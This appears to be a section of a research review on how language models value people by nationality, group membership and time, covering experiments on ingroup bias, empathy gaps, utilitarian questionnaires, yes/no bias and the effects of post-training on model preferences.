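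The tendency to favour people from poorer countries therefore persists in models newer than GPT-4o, at least in forced choices without reasoning. We cannot tell from these lists how strong it is. A model that treated one Congolese life as equal to 1.1 Norwegian lives could produce them, and so could a model that treated it as equal to 20, since even that model would save 60 Norwegians over one Congolese person.

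Asking about people's time instead of their lives produces almost the opposite order. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The researchers changed only the user's country, across 193 countries, and raised the offer from $1 to a maximum of $25 until the model accepted. The average accepted offer was $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa. All five models set the highest amounts for Europeans, and four set the lowest for Africans.

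GPT-5.4 mini took part in both studies. It ranked lives from Indonesia, Bangladesh and Vietnam highest, yet it put a lower price on an hour in Asia than on an hour in any other continent except Africa. These judgments are compatible, because an hour's delay costs a highly paid person more in lost wages. Two of the models gave answers that closely followed national incomes. It would therefore be wrong to say that GPT-5.4 mini simply values Asians more, or less, than Europeans.

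The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2026) covers stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Its country rankings come from asking each model which of two countries it trusts more to be a force for good, and which country's growing influence it would welcome more. The rankings don't measure whose citizens a model would save, so they don't update the GPT-4o result.

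The scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the model picks the higher-rated country. Because the questions contain no quantities, those odds do not mean that the model would trade ten lives in one country for one in the other. A person can distrust the Russian government and still think that a Russian life is worth as much as any other.

A poor opinion of a government may lower the value a model places on the people who live under it. That could explain why Russia and Saudi Arabia often appear at the bottom of Zhou and Ackerman's lists. Researchers could test this by describing the victims as dissidents or children and seeing whether the ranking changes.

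## Models that speak for a group and models that speak for themselves

GPT-4o ranked countries even though it doesn't belong to one. Researchers can also assign a model to a group, either by telling it that it is French or a Republican or by starting a sentence with "We". A model that then favours its assigned group may only be describing how such a person would behave, as a novelist can write a bigot's lines without sharing the bigotry. Testing whether the model favours anyone when it answers as itself requires different experiments.

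### Sentences that begin "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models, prompting many of them with only the words "We are" or "They are". The researchers collected at least 1,000 usable completions of each kind per model, and a separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. A model showed *ingroup solidarity* if its "We are" sentences were more often positive, and *outgroup hostility* if its "They are" sentences were more often negative.

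Of the 56 models that received the bare prompt, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. The table gives both as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Source of the sentences | Odds of a positive sentence, "We" against "They" | Odds of a negative sentence, "They" against "We" |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the bare prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human-written web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Three model families before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
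| The same families afterwards | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Models' replies in real chats | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users' messages in real chats | 1.86 | 2.58 |

The paper's description of the first figure as "93% more likely" overstates the difference, because 1.93 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 30 percent of "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 would mean that about 45 percent of "We are" sentences were positive, which is about 50 percent more.

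The human text came from collections that developers use to train models, so the similarity between the top two rows suggests that the models learned the pattern from human text. Hu and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, which sharply increased both biases. Repeating the training without half of the positive "we" sentences and half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference. When they removed all the sentences of both kinds, the biases fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and solidarity almost disappeared.

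Favouritism is only part of what the models learned. In much of the web text that begins "We are", companies and clubs are describing themselves, and one GPT-2 completion introduced "a group of talented young people". "They are" can refer to a rival group or to objects such as a pair of shoes. Human text has the same mixture, so it is fair to compare the models' scores with those for people's writing. But the scores are hard to compare with Tajfel's results, because his schoolboys knew exactly which group was theirs.

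Removing the bias from inside a trained model has proved harder than removing it from the data. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched two GPT-2 and two Llama models for the internal connections that contribute most to the bias. Disrupting those connections reduced the bias more than disrupting the same number of randomly chosen ones, but it also made the models considerably worse at judging grammar and predicting ordinary text.

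### Predicting how much an outsider suffers

A more specific test has the model take on an identity and judge someone else's feelings. In Hou, Daumé and Rudinger's *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), a prompt might tell the model that it is a white person and then present a Black person's account of feeling sad after a string of job rejections. The model rates the strength of that sadness from 0 to 100. The researchers used 6,050 real accounts of emotional events and varied the race, nationality or religion of both the *perceiver*, the person the model plays, and the *experiencer*, the person who felt the emotion.

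Their gap score is the average rating when the two share a group, minus the average when they do not, divided by the spread of the averages for all pairings. The scores for the default prompt were:

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

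The religion scores of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B could be due to chance alone. The 70B model, by far the largest of the four, had the smallest gap overall, and with some prompts it gave slightly higher ratings to people of other religions.

Multiplying a score by the spread converts it back to points on the rating scale. For Llama 3.1 8B and nationality, the gap is about 29 points out of 100. It falls to about 17 when the account names the emotion, and rises to about 74 when the prompt includes strongly worded instructions to stay in character. In that version, the average rating for foreigners must have been below 20. A real French person is unlikely to think that foreigners feel almost nothing when they lose a job, so the model seems to have produced a caricature.

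Whether the smaller gaps are biased depends on what the rating is meant to represent. If it is an estimate of the experiencer's emotion, any gap is a mistake, because each account appears with every label and its writer felt the same regardless. If it is a prediction of what a perceiver from a given group would say, a gap could be accurate. Psychologists have found that people empathise less with outsiders, and some of Llama 3.1 8B's ratings reflect real conflicts. Its lowest rating for any pair of nationalities was for a Palestinian perceiver and an Israeli experiencer. But Hou and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same accounts, so we can't tell how a gap of 29 points compares with the gap people would show.

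### Simulated partisans and real ones

Early experiments with political and cultural identities had the same limitation. In Dong, Zhunis and colleagues' *I Am Not Them* (2024), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 took on an individualist or a collectivist identity. On average, their agreement with the other side's values fell about three times as much as their agreement with their own side's values rose.

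Later that year, *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o rate Republican and Democratic value statements from −3 to +3. With a Republican identity, it rated the Republican statements 2.43 points higher than it had without an identity, and the Democratic ones 2.97 points lower. With a Democratic identity, it rated the Democratic statements 0.41 points higher and the Republican ones 1.02 points lower. The Democratic result exaggerates hostility to the other party relative to support for its own, because GPT-4o already rated the Democratic statements at 2.43 without an identity and that score could rise by only 0.57. Rejecting the other party's policies is also different from treating its supporters worse.

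Political scientists have used money games to test how partisans treat the other party's supporters. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these experiments with three language models. Two used the dictator game and two used the *trust game*, in which one player sends money to another, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return.

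The researchers had base models invent long life stories in answer to interview questions. They matched each real participant with the demographically closest invented one, told the model what year it was, and reminded it of its identity during the game. For comparison, they ran a version that replaced the life story with a short list of traits such as age, income and party. The table shows how much more players gave to a supporter of their own party than to a supporter of the opposing party. The simulated figures are for Mixtral 8x22B, the most accurate of the three models.

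| Experiment | Player's party | People | Model with life story | Model with list of traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, published 2015 | Democrat | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| | Republican | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Dictator game, published 2021 | Democrat | 2.46 | 2.62 | 2.15 |
| | Republican | 2.33 | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| Trust game, published 2018 | Democrat | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| | Republican | 1.22 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
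| Trust game, published 2021 | Democrat | 2.11 | 2.15 | 1.92 |
| | Republican | 1.76 | 1.31 | 0.54 |

Across all three models, the simulated gap differed from the human gap by an average of 0.17 with life stories and 0.51 with lists of traits. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the original experiments, which would make the match less impressive, but the life-story and trait-list versions would both have had that advantage.

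The favouritism in the life-story column mostly matches how Americans behave. A simulation would be inaccurate if its partisans treated everyone alike or were too hostile. Given a list of traits, Qwen 2.5 72B produced a gap of 1.66 for Democrats in the 2015 experiment, two and a half times the real one. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Without the date and the reminders, one model's simulated Republicans gave exactly the same average amount to both parties.

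### Arbitrary teams

Putting a model on a meaningless team removes most of this human background, since members of a Blue team have no well-known way to behave. Chen (2026) did this with 18 models in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. Eight copies of a model, in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points between members of their own group and the other group. Each copy then made separate test decisions, with or without the group labels and with or without a log of the earlier rounds.

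Chen ran two versions of the task. In one, the model divides ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and can keep none. In the other, it can also keep points for itself, so giving more means keeping fewer. Favouritism is the number of points the model gives the member of its own group minus the number it gives the outsider.

| Model | Effect of the label, free giving | Effect of the label, costly giving | Added by the log, costly giving |
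|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Chen thinks the label has a large effect mostly because the model gives up nothing of its own. That is a fair warning about how models would behave when they have something at stake. But Tajfel's schoolboys also divided money between other boys and kept none of it, so the version in which the model gives up nothing is closer to the human experiment.

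To find out why the log had such a strong effect, Chen replaced it with invented histories. When both groups had shared equally in these histories, favouritism fell to almost zero. When the model's own group had favoured the other group, the model did too. This held for all 15 OpenAI models in the study, so they were copying their group's past behaviour. Eleven of the 15 also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group.

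The even splits by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are the best evidence here that some current models do not favour a group merely because a prompt assigns them to it. Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. But its behaviour can change, as it responded strongly to an invented history in which each group had favoured its own. The results for smaller models also depend on wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the log's effect on GPT-4.1 mini.

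### What people do and what the model would do

Asking a model both what people do and what it would do helps distinguish imitation from endorsement. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) did this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.1. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The culprit is a stranger to the witness, or an acquaintance, friend or relative, and the crime ranges from minor to critical. The model answers one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would ("Do you report it in that situation?").

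The models judged reporting to be right in more than 90 percent of cases and answered that they would report in about as many. They predicted that people would report in only about half, with the rate falling steeply as the relationship became closer. When a best friend had burgled a house, o3-mini wrote that reporting was right because personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act, but it predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

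These models therefore described favouritism towards friends and family but endorsed little of it, though their own answers became slightly more lenient for relatives. Personal ties also swayed models less than they swayed people in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas.

The predictions may not be accurate. Four people assessed 80 of the scenarios, and their answers matched the models' predictions fairly well. But according to the paper's description of the method, they decided whether each crime *should* be reported, which is a poor check on whether people would report it.

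The model's own "decision" also has no consequences for it, since it has no brother to lose, and it may treat "Do you report it?" as another way of asking what is right. Its answer still matters to a user who asks for advice about a real brother, because the advice would probably follow the model's judgment of what is right rather than its estimate of what most families do.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

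Psychologists often measure impartiality by asking people about it directly. *Utilitarianism* holds that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Guy Kahane and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018 to measure two parts of that view separately. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

Five statements measure impartial beneficence. One, which *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints, is that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those "especially close to them either physically or emotionally". Four more statements measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to help more. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. A strict utilitarian would agree with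 both kinds of statement, but many people accept one kind and reject the other.

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models. Each model answered every statement 60 times, ten times for each of six versions of the instructions. Some versions reversed the answer scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". Once the reversed answers were converted to match the rest, a model that always answered 7 would average near the midpoint of 4, and its answers would vary widely. The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 scores because the answers varied too much.

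| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | Discarded |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither lay people nor philosophers of any school they compared. The rejection of instrumental harm is the firmer result, since 10 of the 11 usable scores for endorsing it were below the human average. On impartial beneficence, 11 of 14 models scored above the human average, but the highest scores came from small models. GPT-4 matched the human average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored below it. All of these models date from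 2024 or earlier, and given the trend with size, today's models may not be especially impartial by this measure.

The human average comes from only 282 people, most of whom had attended college, but a survey of 15,420 people in Latin America gave similar figures, 3.88 and 3.38. The researchers also had GPT-4 write 90 new statements, which three experts checked. Nine models gave broadly similar answers to the new statements, so the results do not depend on the original nine.

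A high score for impartial beneficence is still ambiguous. Only one of the five statements mentions favouring people one is close to. Three others are about a person's duty to give up a leg, a kidney or unneeded money to help others, and a model has none of these. Agreeing with any of the statements also counts as utilitarian, so a model that tends to approve of generous-sounding statements would look impartial.

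### From impartial statements to impartial choices

None of these teams gave one model both the Oxford scale and a set of choices between relatives, compatriots and strangers. Results from separate experiments give some reason to doubt that the scale would predict those choices. Llama 3 8B endorsed impartial beneficence much more strongly than Llama 3 70B did, but in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B had the largest empathy gap and Llama 3.1 70B the smallest. The 8B model also scored high for in-group bias in Malberg and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose, because the versions differ and both experiments gave the model a role, but the smaller model's endorsement of impartiality did not carry over to the roles it was given.

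GPT-4o's neutrality between countries is another example, since it disappeared when the model was forced to choose. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such gaps between general principles and particular judgments are common enough that researchers have called them "moral hypocrisy". *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, warns that questionnaire results do not necessarily reflect stable moral beliefs.

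Models' statements predict their choices better when they are about the choice itself. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and 19 model configurations decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, or left it to chance. The patients were alike except that one had a history of harmful behaviour. People were much more willing than models to hold that history against the patient, and models rated doing so as more unfair (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people). The models' fairness ratings matched their decisions, but their views of the patient's responsibility did not affect who got the kidney.

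To test for parochial bias in the same way, researchers could ask a model whether a rescuer may save one compatriot over two foreigners, then have it choose between them in a separate conversation. The same pair of questions about a user's sister and two strangers would show whether the model makes an exception for family. A model could consistently allow the exception for the sister but not for the compatriot, since many defenders of special duties accept them toward family but not toward compatriots.

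## What post-training changes

The chat models in these experiments had all gone through post-training, so their answers mix what they learned from ordinary text with what their developers taught them afterwards. Three kinds of comparison can help separate the two, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models of different makes, sizes and ages | Which patterns are more common in newer or larger models | The cause, since the models differ in data, size, design and post-training all at once |
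| A base model and its own tuned version | That post-training as a whole changed the answers | Which step of post-training was responsible |
| One model before and after training toward a chosen target | That this particular training changed the answers | Whether developers' usual training has the same effect |

### Newer and larger models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models: a large one, a smaller one and an older one (for example, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2) from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Every model answered 16 questions from psychology experiments. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (wrong by standard economic theory, in the way most people are)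 or neither.

Newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer models moved toward correct answers rather than human-like ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Larger models gave fewer rational answers to the preference questions than smaller ones, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

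Time preference was among the six, tested with one question about hyperbolic discounting. GPT-4 gave the rational answer in all 100 attempts. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer in all 100, and Llama 3 70B gave it in 93. GPT-4's result is compatible with the steep discount rate Goli and Singh found, since a model can discount the future steeply without being present-biased.

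These models differ starkly, but asking one question 100 times shows only that each model answers that question consistently. The trend across generations also pools all six preference questions, so it does not show that newer models' discounting became more hyperbolic.

Bini and colleagues suspect that learning from human ratings made the newer models more human-like. Their comparison cannot test this, because all 12 models had been trained on human ratings. The newer models were also trained on far more text. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about eight times as many as Llama 2.

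Another experiment in the same paper suggests how exposure to more text could have this effect. On three questions about risk, the researchers gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors and told them to avoid these errors. Rational answers fell by about 29 percent and human-like answers rose by about 20 percent. Raiyan's lesson about the identifiable victim effect backfired in a similar way. A model exposed to more text about human errors may reproduce more of them even if no rater rewarded it for that.

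### Before and after chatbot training

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) contains the best-known comparison of a base model with its tuned version. The study first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

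The models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people in the moral dilemmas, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing. They were also more altruistic than people in the problems about the common good.

Omission bias may account for some of that altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

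The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. For example, a user might be on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it has given opposite recommendations. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

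Either habit can look like a view about how much numbers matter. If saving the larger group requires action, a model biased toward inaction will seem insensitive to how many people die. In the same case, a model biased toward answering "no" will seem equally insensitive if asked "Should I act?" but very sensitive if asked "Should I stand by?".

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. Only the chat version had them. The base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. They conclude that the biases probably come from training the model to be a chatbot.

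The base model could show no lean towards "no" or inaction simply because it answers almost at random. That explanation is less likely for Centaur, which also shows no such lean but was trained to predict what people choose in experiments, so it is an important control. The comparison still covers only one family of models, and it treats chatbot training as a single step, although that training combines example replies, human ratings and safety training.

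None of the experiments on money described earlier compared a base model with its tuned version. For donations, both versions of Llama 3 70B were tested. The tuned model gave much more to everyone, but it favoured the named child by only 13 cents more than the base model did.

Other biases seem to be present before post-training. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* found that chat models learning from past rewards favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher rewards. It also gives preliminary evidence of this bias in models without fine-tuning. Another team studied 32 cognitive biases by training each base model on the instruction data used for another model with different biases. The biases depended mainly on the base model, and the instruction data only modified them. Hu and colleagues found that the preference for "we" over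 "they" also comes partly from ordinary web text.

These results are compatible with those of Cheung and colleagues. A model can learn favouritism from the web, where it is common, but people rarely say "no" to both versions of a question, so this habit plausibly comes from somewhere else. Swapping the instruction data changed only the example replies, so it doesn't show what effect human ratings have.

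Sources conflict more directly on whether post-training makes models more human-like in general. If human ratings have the effect Bini and colleagues suspect, chatbots should be better stand-ins for people than base models are. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study that found the opposite. The study's researchers recommend using base models, or models trained specifically to simulate behaviour, such as Centaur.

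The two studies may measure different things. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to the discounting question 100 times out of 100. That matches the majority of people, but a hundred people would not all give the same answer, so the model would simulate a group of people poorly.

### The "no" bias in newer models

The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found it in an earlier generation of models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

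Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Some prompts listed "yes" first and others "no". Other prompts replaced these words with neutral labels such as A and B, to test whether a model tends to affirm whatever it is asked, even without the word "yes".

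Each pull in the table can range from −1 to +1, and 0 means no bias. Negative numbers in the first two columns mean a lean towards "no", and positive numbers in the last column mean a lean towards affirming.

| Model, without reasoning | Yes–no bias in the usual test | Part due to the words themselves | Pull towards affirming, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
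| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Most of the remaining bias in the two Claude models came from the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test, yet it had the strongest tendency of any model tested to affirm what it was asked, so chatbot training does not always produce a lean towards "no". Huang did not test base models, so the study cannot show what caused either pattern.

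The biases were largest in dilemmas where the model rated the two options similarly. When a model rated one option far above the other, it usually gave the same verdict under both wordings. This affects experiments that measure the point where a model switches between options, such as the number of lives that would justify a sacrifice. Near that point the model rates the options almost equally, so the wording has the most influence.

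Letting models answer in their own words avoids much of the problem. When Huang did this and had a second model classify the decisions, the classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions.

### Training toward a chosen target

The clearest way to show that training can change a model's preferences is to train it toward preferences chosen in advance. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected members of the public to discuss a contested issue. The researchers used the larger Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the citizens. They drew each citizen's age, job, income and home state from US census data and assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans at random.

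Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 choices between two outcomes. The researchers then trained the smaller model to reproduce the votes on 10,196 of these choices. If four of the six citizens preferred outcome A, training pushed the model towards choosing A two-thirds of the time. The training also penalised changes in how the model processed ordinary text, to protect its other abilities.

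Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 percent to 90.6 percent on the 2,550 choices held back for testing. The paper also reports that the model's political bias visibly decreased.

This is good evidence that training can change a model's stated preferences, but the test was fairly easy. All the choices came from the same 373 outcomes, so each appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model could do well by learning roughly how much the assembly liked each outcome, without learning any principle that would apply to new ones. Its answers to open-ended questions also became slightly less consistent with its fitted utilities. It picked the option with the highest utility in 36.6 percent of these questions before training and 30.0 percent afterwards.

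Training a model on the votes of such an assembly may not make it more impartial either. The simulated citizens were all US residents and were instructed to take their "personal biases" into account. If they favoured Americans, the training could replace a preference for people in poorer countries with a preference for Americans. Mazeika and colleagues do not report exchange rates between countries for the retrained model.

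Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, chose a more precise target. They first measured how 12 models choose between investments, using the formula

value = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, but their values of β varied almost fourfold. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β. For each pair of investments, they calculated the difference in value under the target β and trained the model to choose between the two with the corresponding odds.

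The table applies the formula to a safer investment, with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 15, and a riskier one, with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 40.

| β | Value of the safer investment | Value of the riskier investment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (first target) | 7.97 | 11.83 | Riskier |
| 0.0045 (second target) | 6.70 | 4.15 | Safer |
| 0.009 (the model before training) | 5.40 | −3.70 | Safer |

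Buchanan and Foster report that the trained model's choices closely matched both targets. Both targets were below the model's original β, so training made the model more tolerant of risk each time. The experiment does not show whether training could make it more cautious.

The model's original preference was also weak. It would have chosen the safer investment in the table only an estimated 59 percent of the time. The same difference in value affected Gemma 4 31B's choices almost 40 times as strongly, and a preference that firm might be harder to change.

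Neither team tried to change time preference or scope sensitivity. *Story Imprinting* comes closest, but its training changed models' answers about future generations partly in ways its designers did not choose. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) targets patience and tests its method on advice about sums and delays, but it alters the model's activations as it answers instead of retraining it.

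Buchanan and Foster's method would be easy to adapt to time. A researcher could choose a discount rate, calculate the value of each payment, and train the model to choose accordingly. The test afterwards should include new sums and pairs of dates that are both far in the future. It should also include choices about lives, because the model could become patient about money and still give little weight to people in 2126.

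### Possible mechanisms

Raters may reward warmth. They are likely to prefer a reply that offers more help to a suffering child, and training on their ratings would then make models more generous. The altruism that Cheung and colleagues found is consistent with this idea, as are the larger gifts from the tuned Llama 3 70B, but neither result isolates the effect of the ratings from the rest of post-training. Warmth alone also doesn't explain why the models in Cheung's study were no more altruistic than people when helping required action.

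Researchers could test this idea directly. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which replies raters will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Researchers could give the reward model pairs of replies that are identical except that one gives $5 to a named child and the other gives $5 to a famine fund. A higher score for the first reply would mean that training rewards the identifiable victim effect. The same test would work for replies that favour a compatriot or recommend spending now.

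Training could also teach caution and even-handedness. A chatbot that recommends a harmful action embarrasses its developer more than one that recommends doing nothing, so developers have a reason to train models to be cautious. This would explain why the chat version of Llama 3.1 preferred inaction and the base model did not. It could also explain why GPT-4o answered "No preference" to questions about countries, though not why it favoured poorer countries when forced to choose. Nobody has asked GPT-4o's base model the same questions.

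Written principles are one way to teach such habits. Bini and colleagues note that Anthropic combines human ratings with Constitutional AI, a method that trains Claude to follow principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. These principles are too broad to specify how a model should weigh a foreigner against a compatriot, or a person born a century from now against one alive today. A more specific principle would show only what the developer wanted, and researchers would still have to test whether the model follows it.

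Reasoning training may make models rely more on calculation. The best evidence is Samway and colleagues' finding that reasoning models chose to save the larger group more often than similar non-reasoning models did. The effect does not extend to every kind of calculation, since in the job-search task Phi 4 Reasoning's answers were harder to fit to any discount factor than those of the ordinary Phi 4.

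The effects of training are also hard to separate from the effects of reasoning before answering. When Huang turned reasoning on in Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving its training unchanged, the model's yes–no bias shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21. Some of the differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones may therefore come from the reasoning they do on each question rather than from lasting changes to their preferences.

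Turning reasoning on does not guarantee that a model will reason. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5 percent of Huang's questions. An experiment that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" needs to record how much reasoning the model wrote, or it may be comparing two sets of immediate answers.
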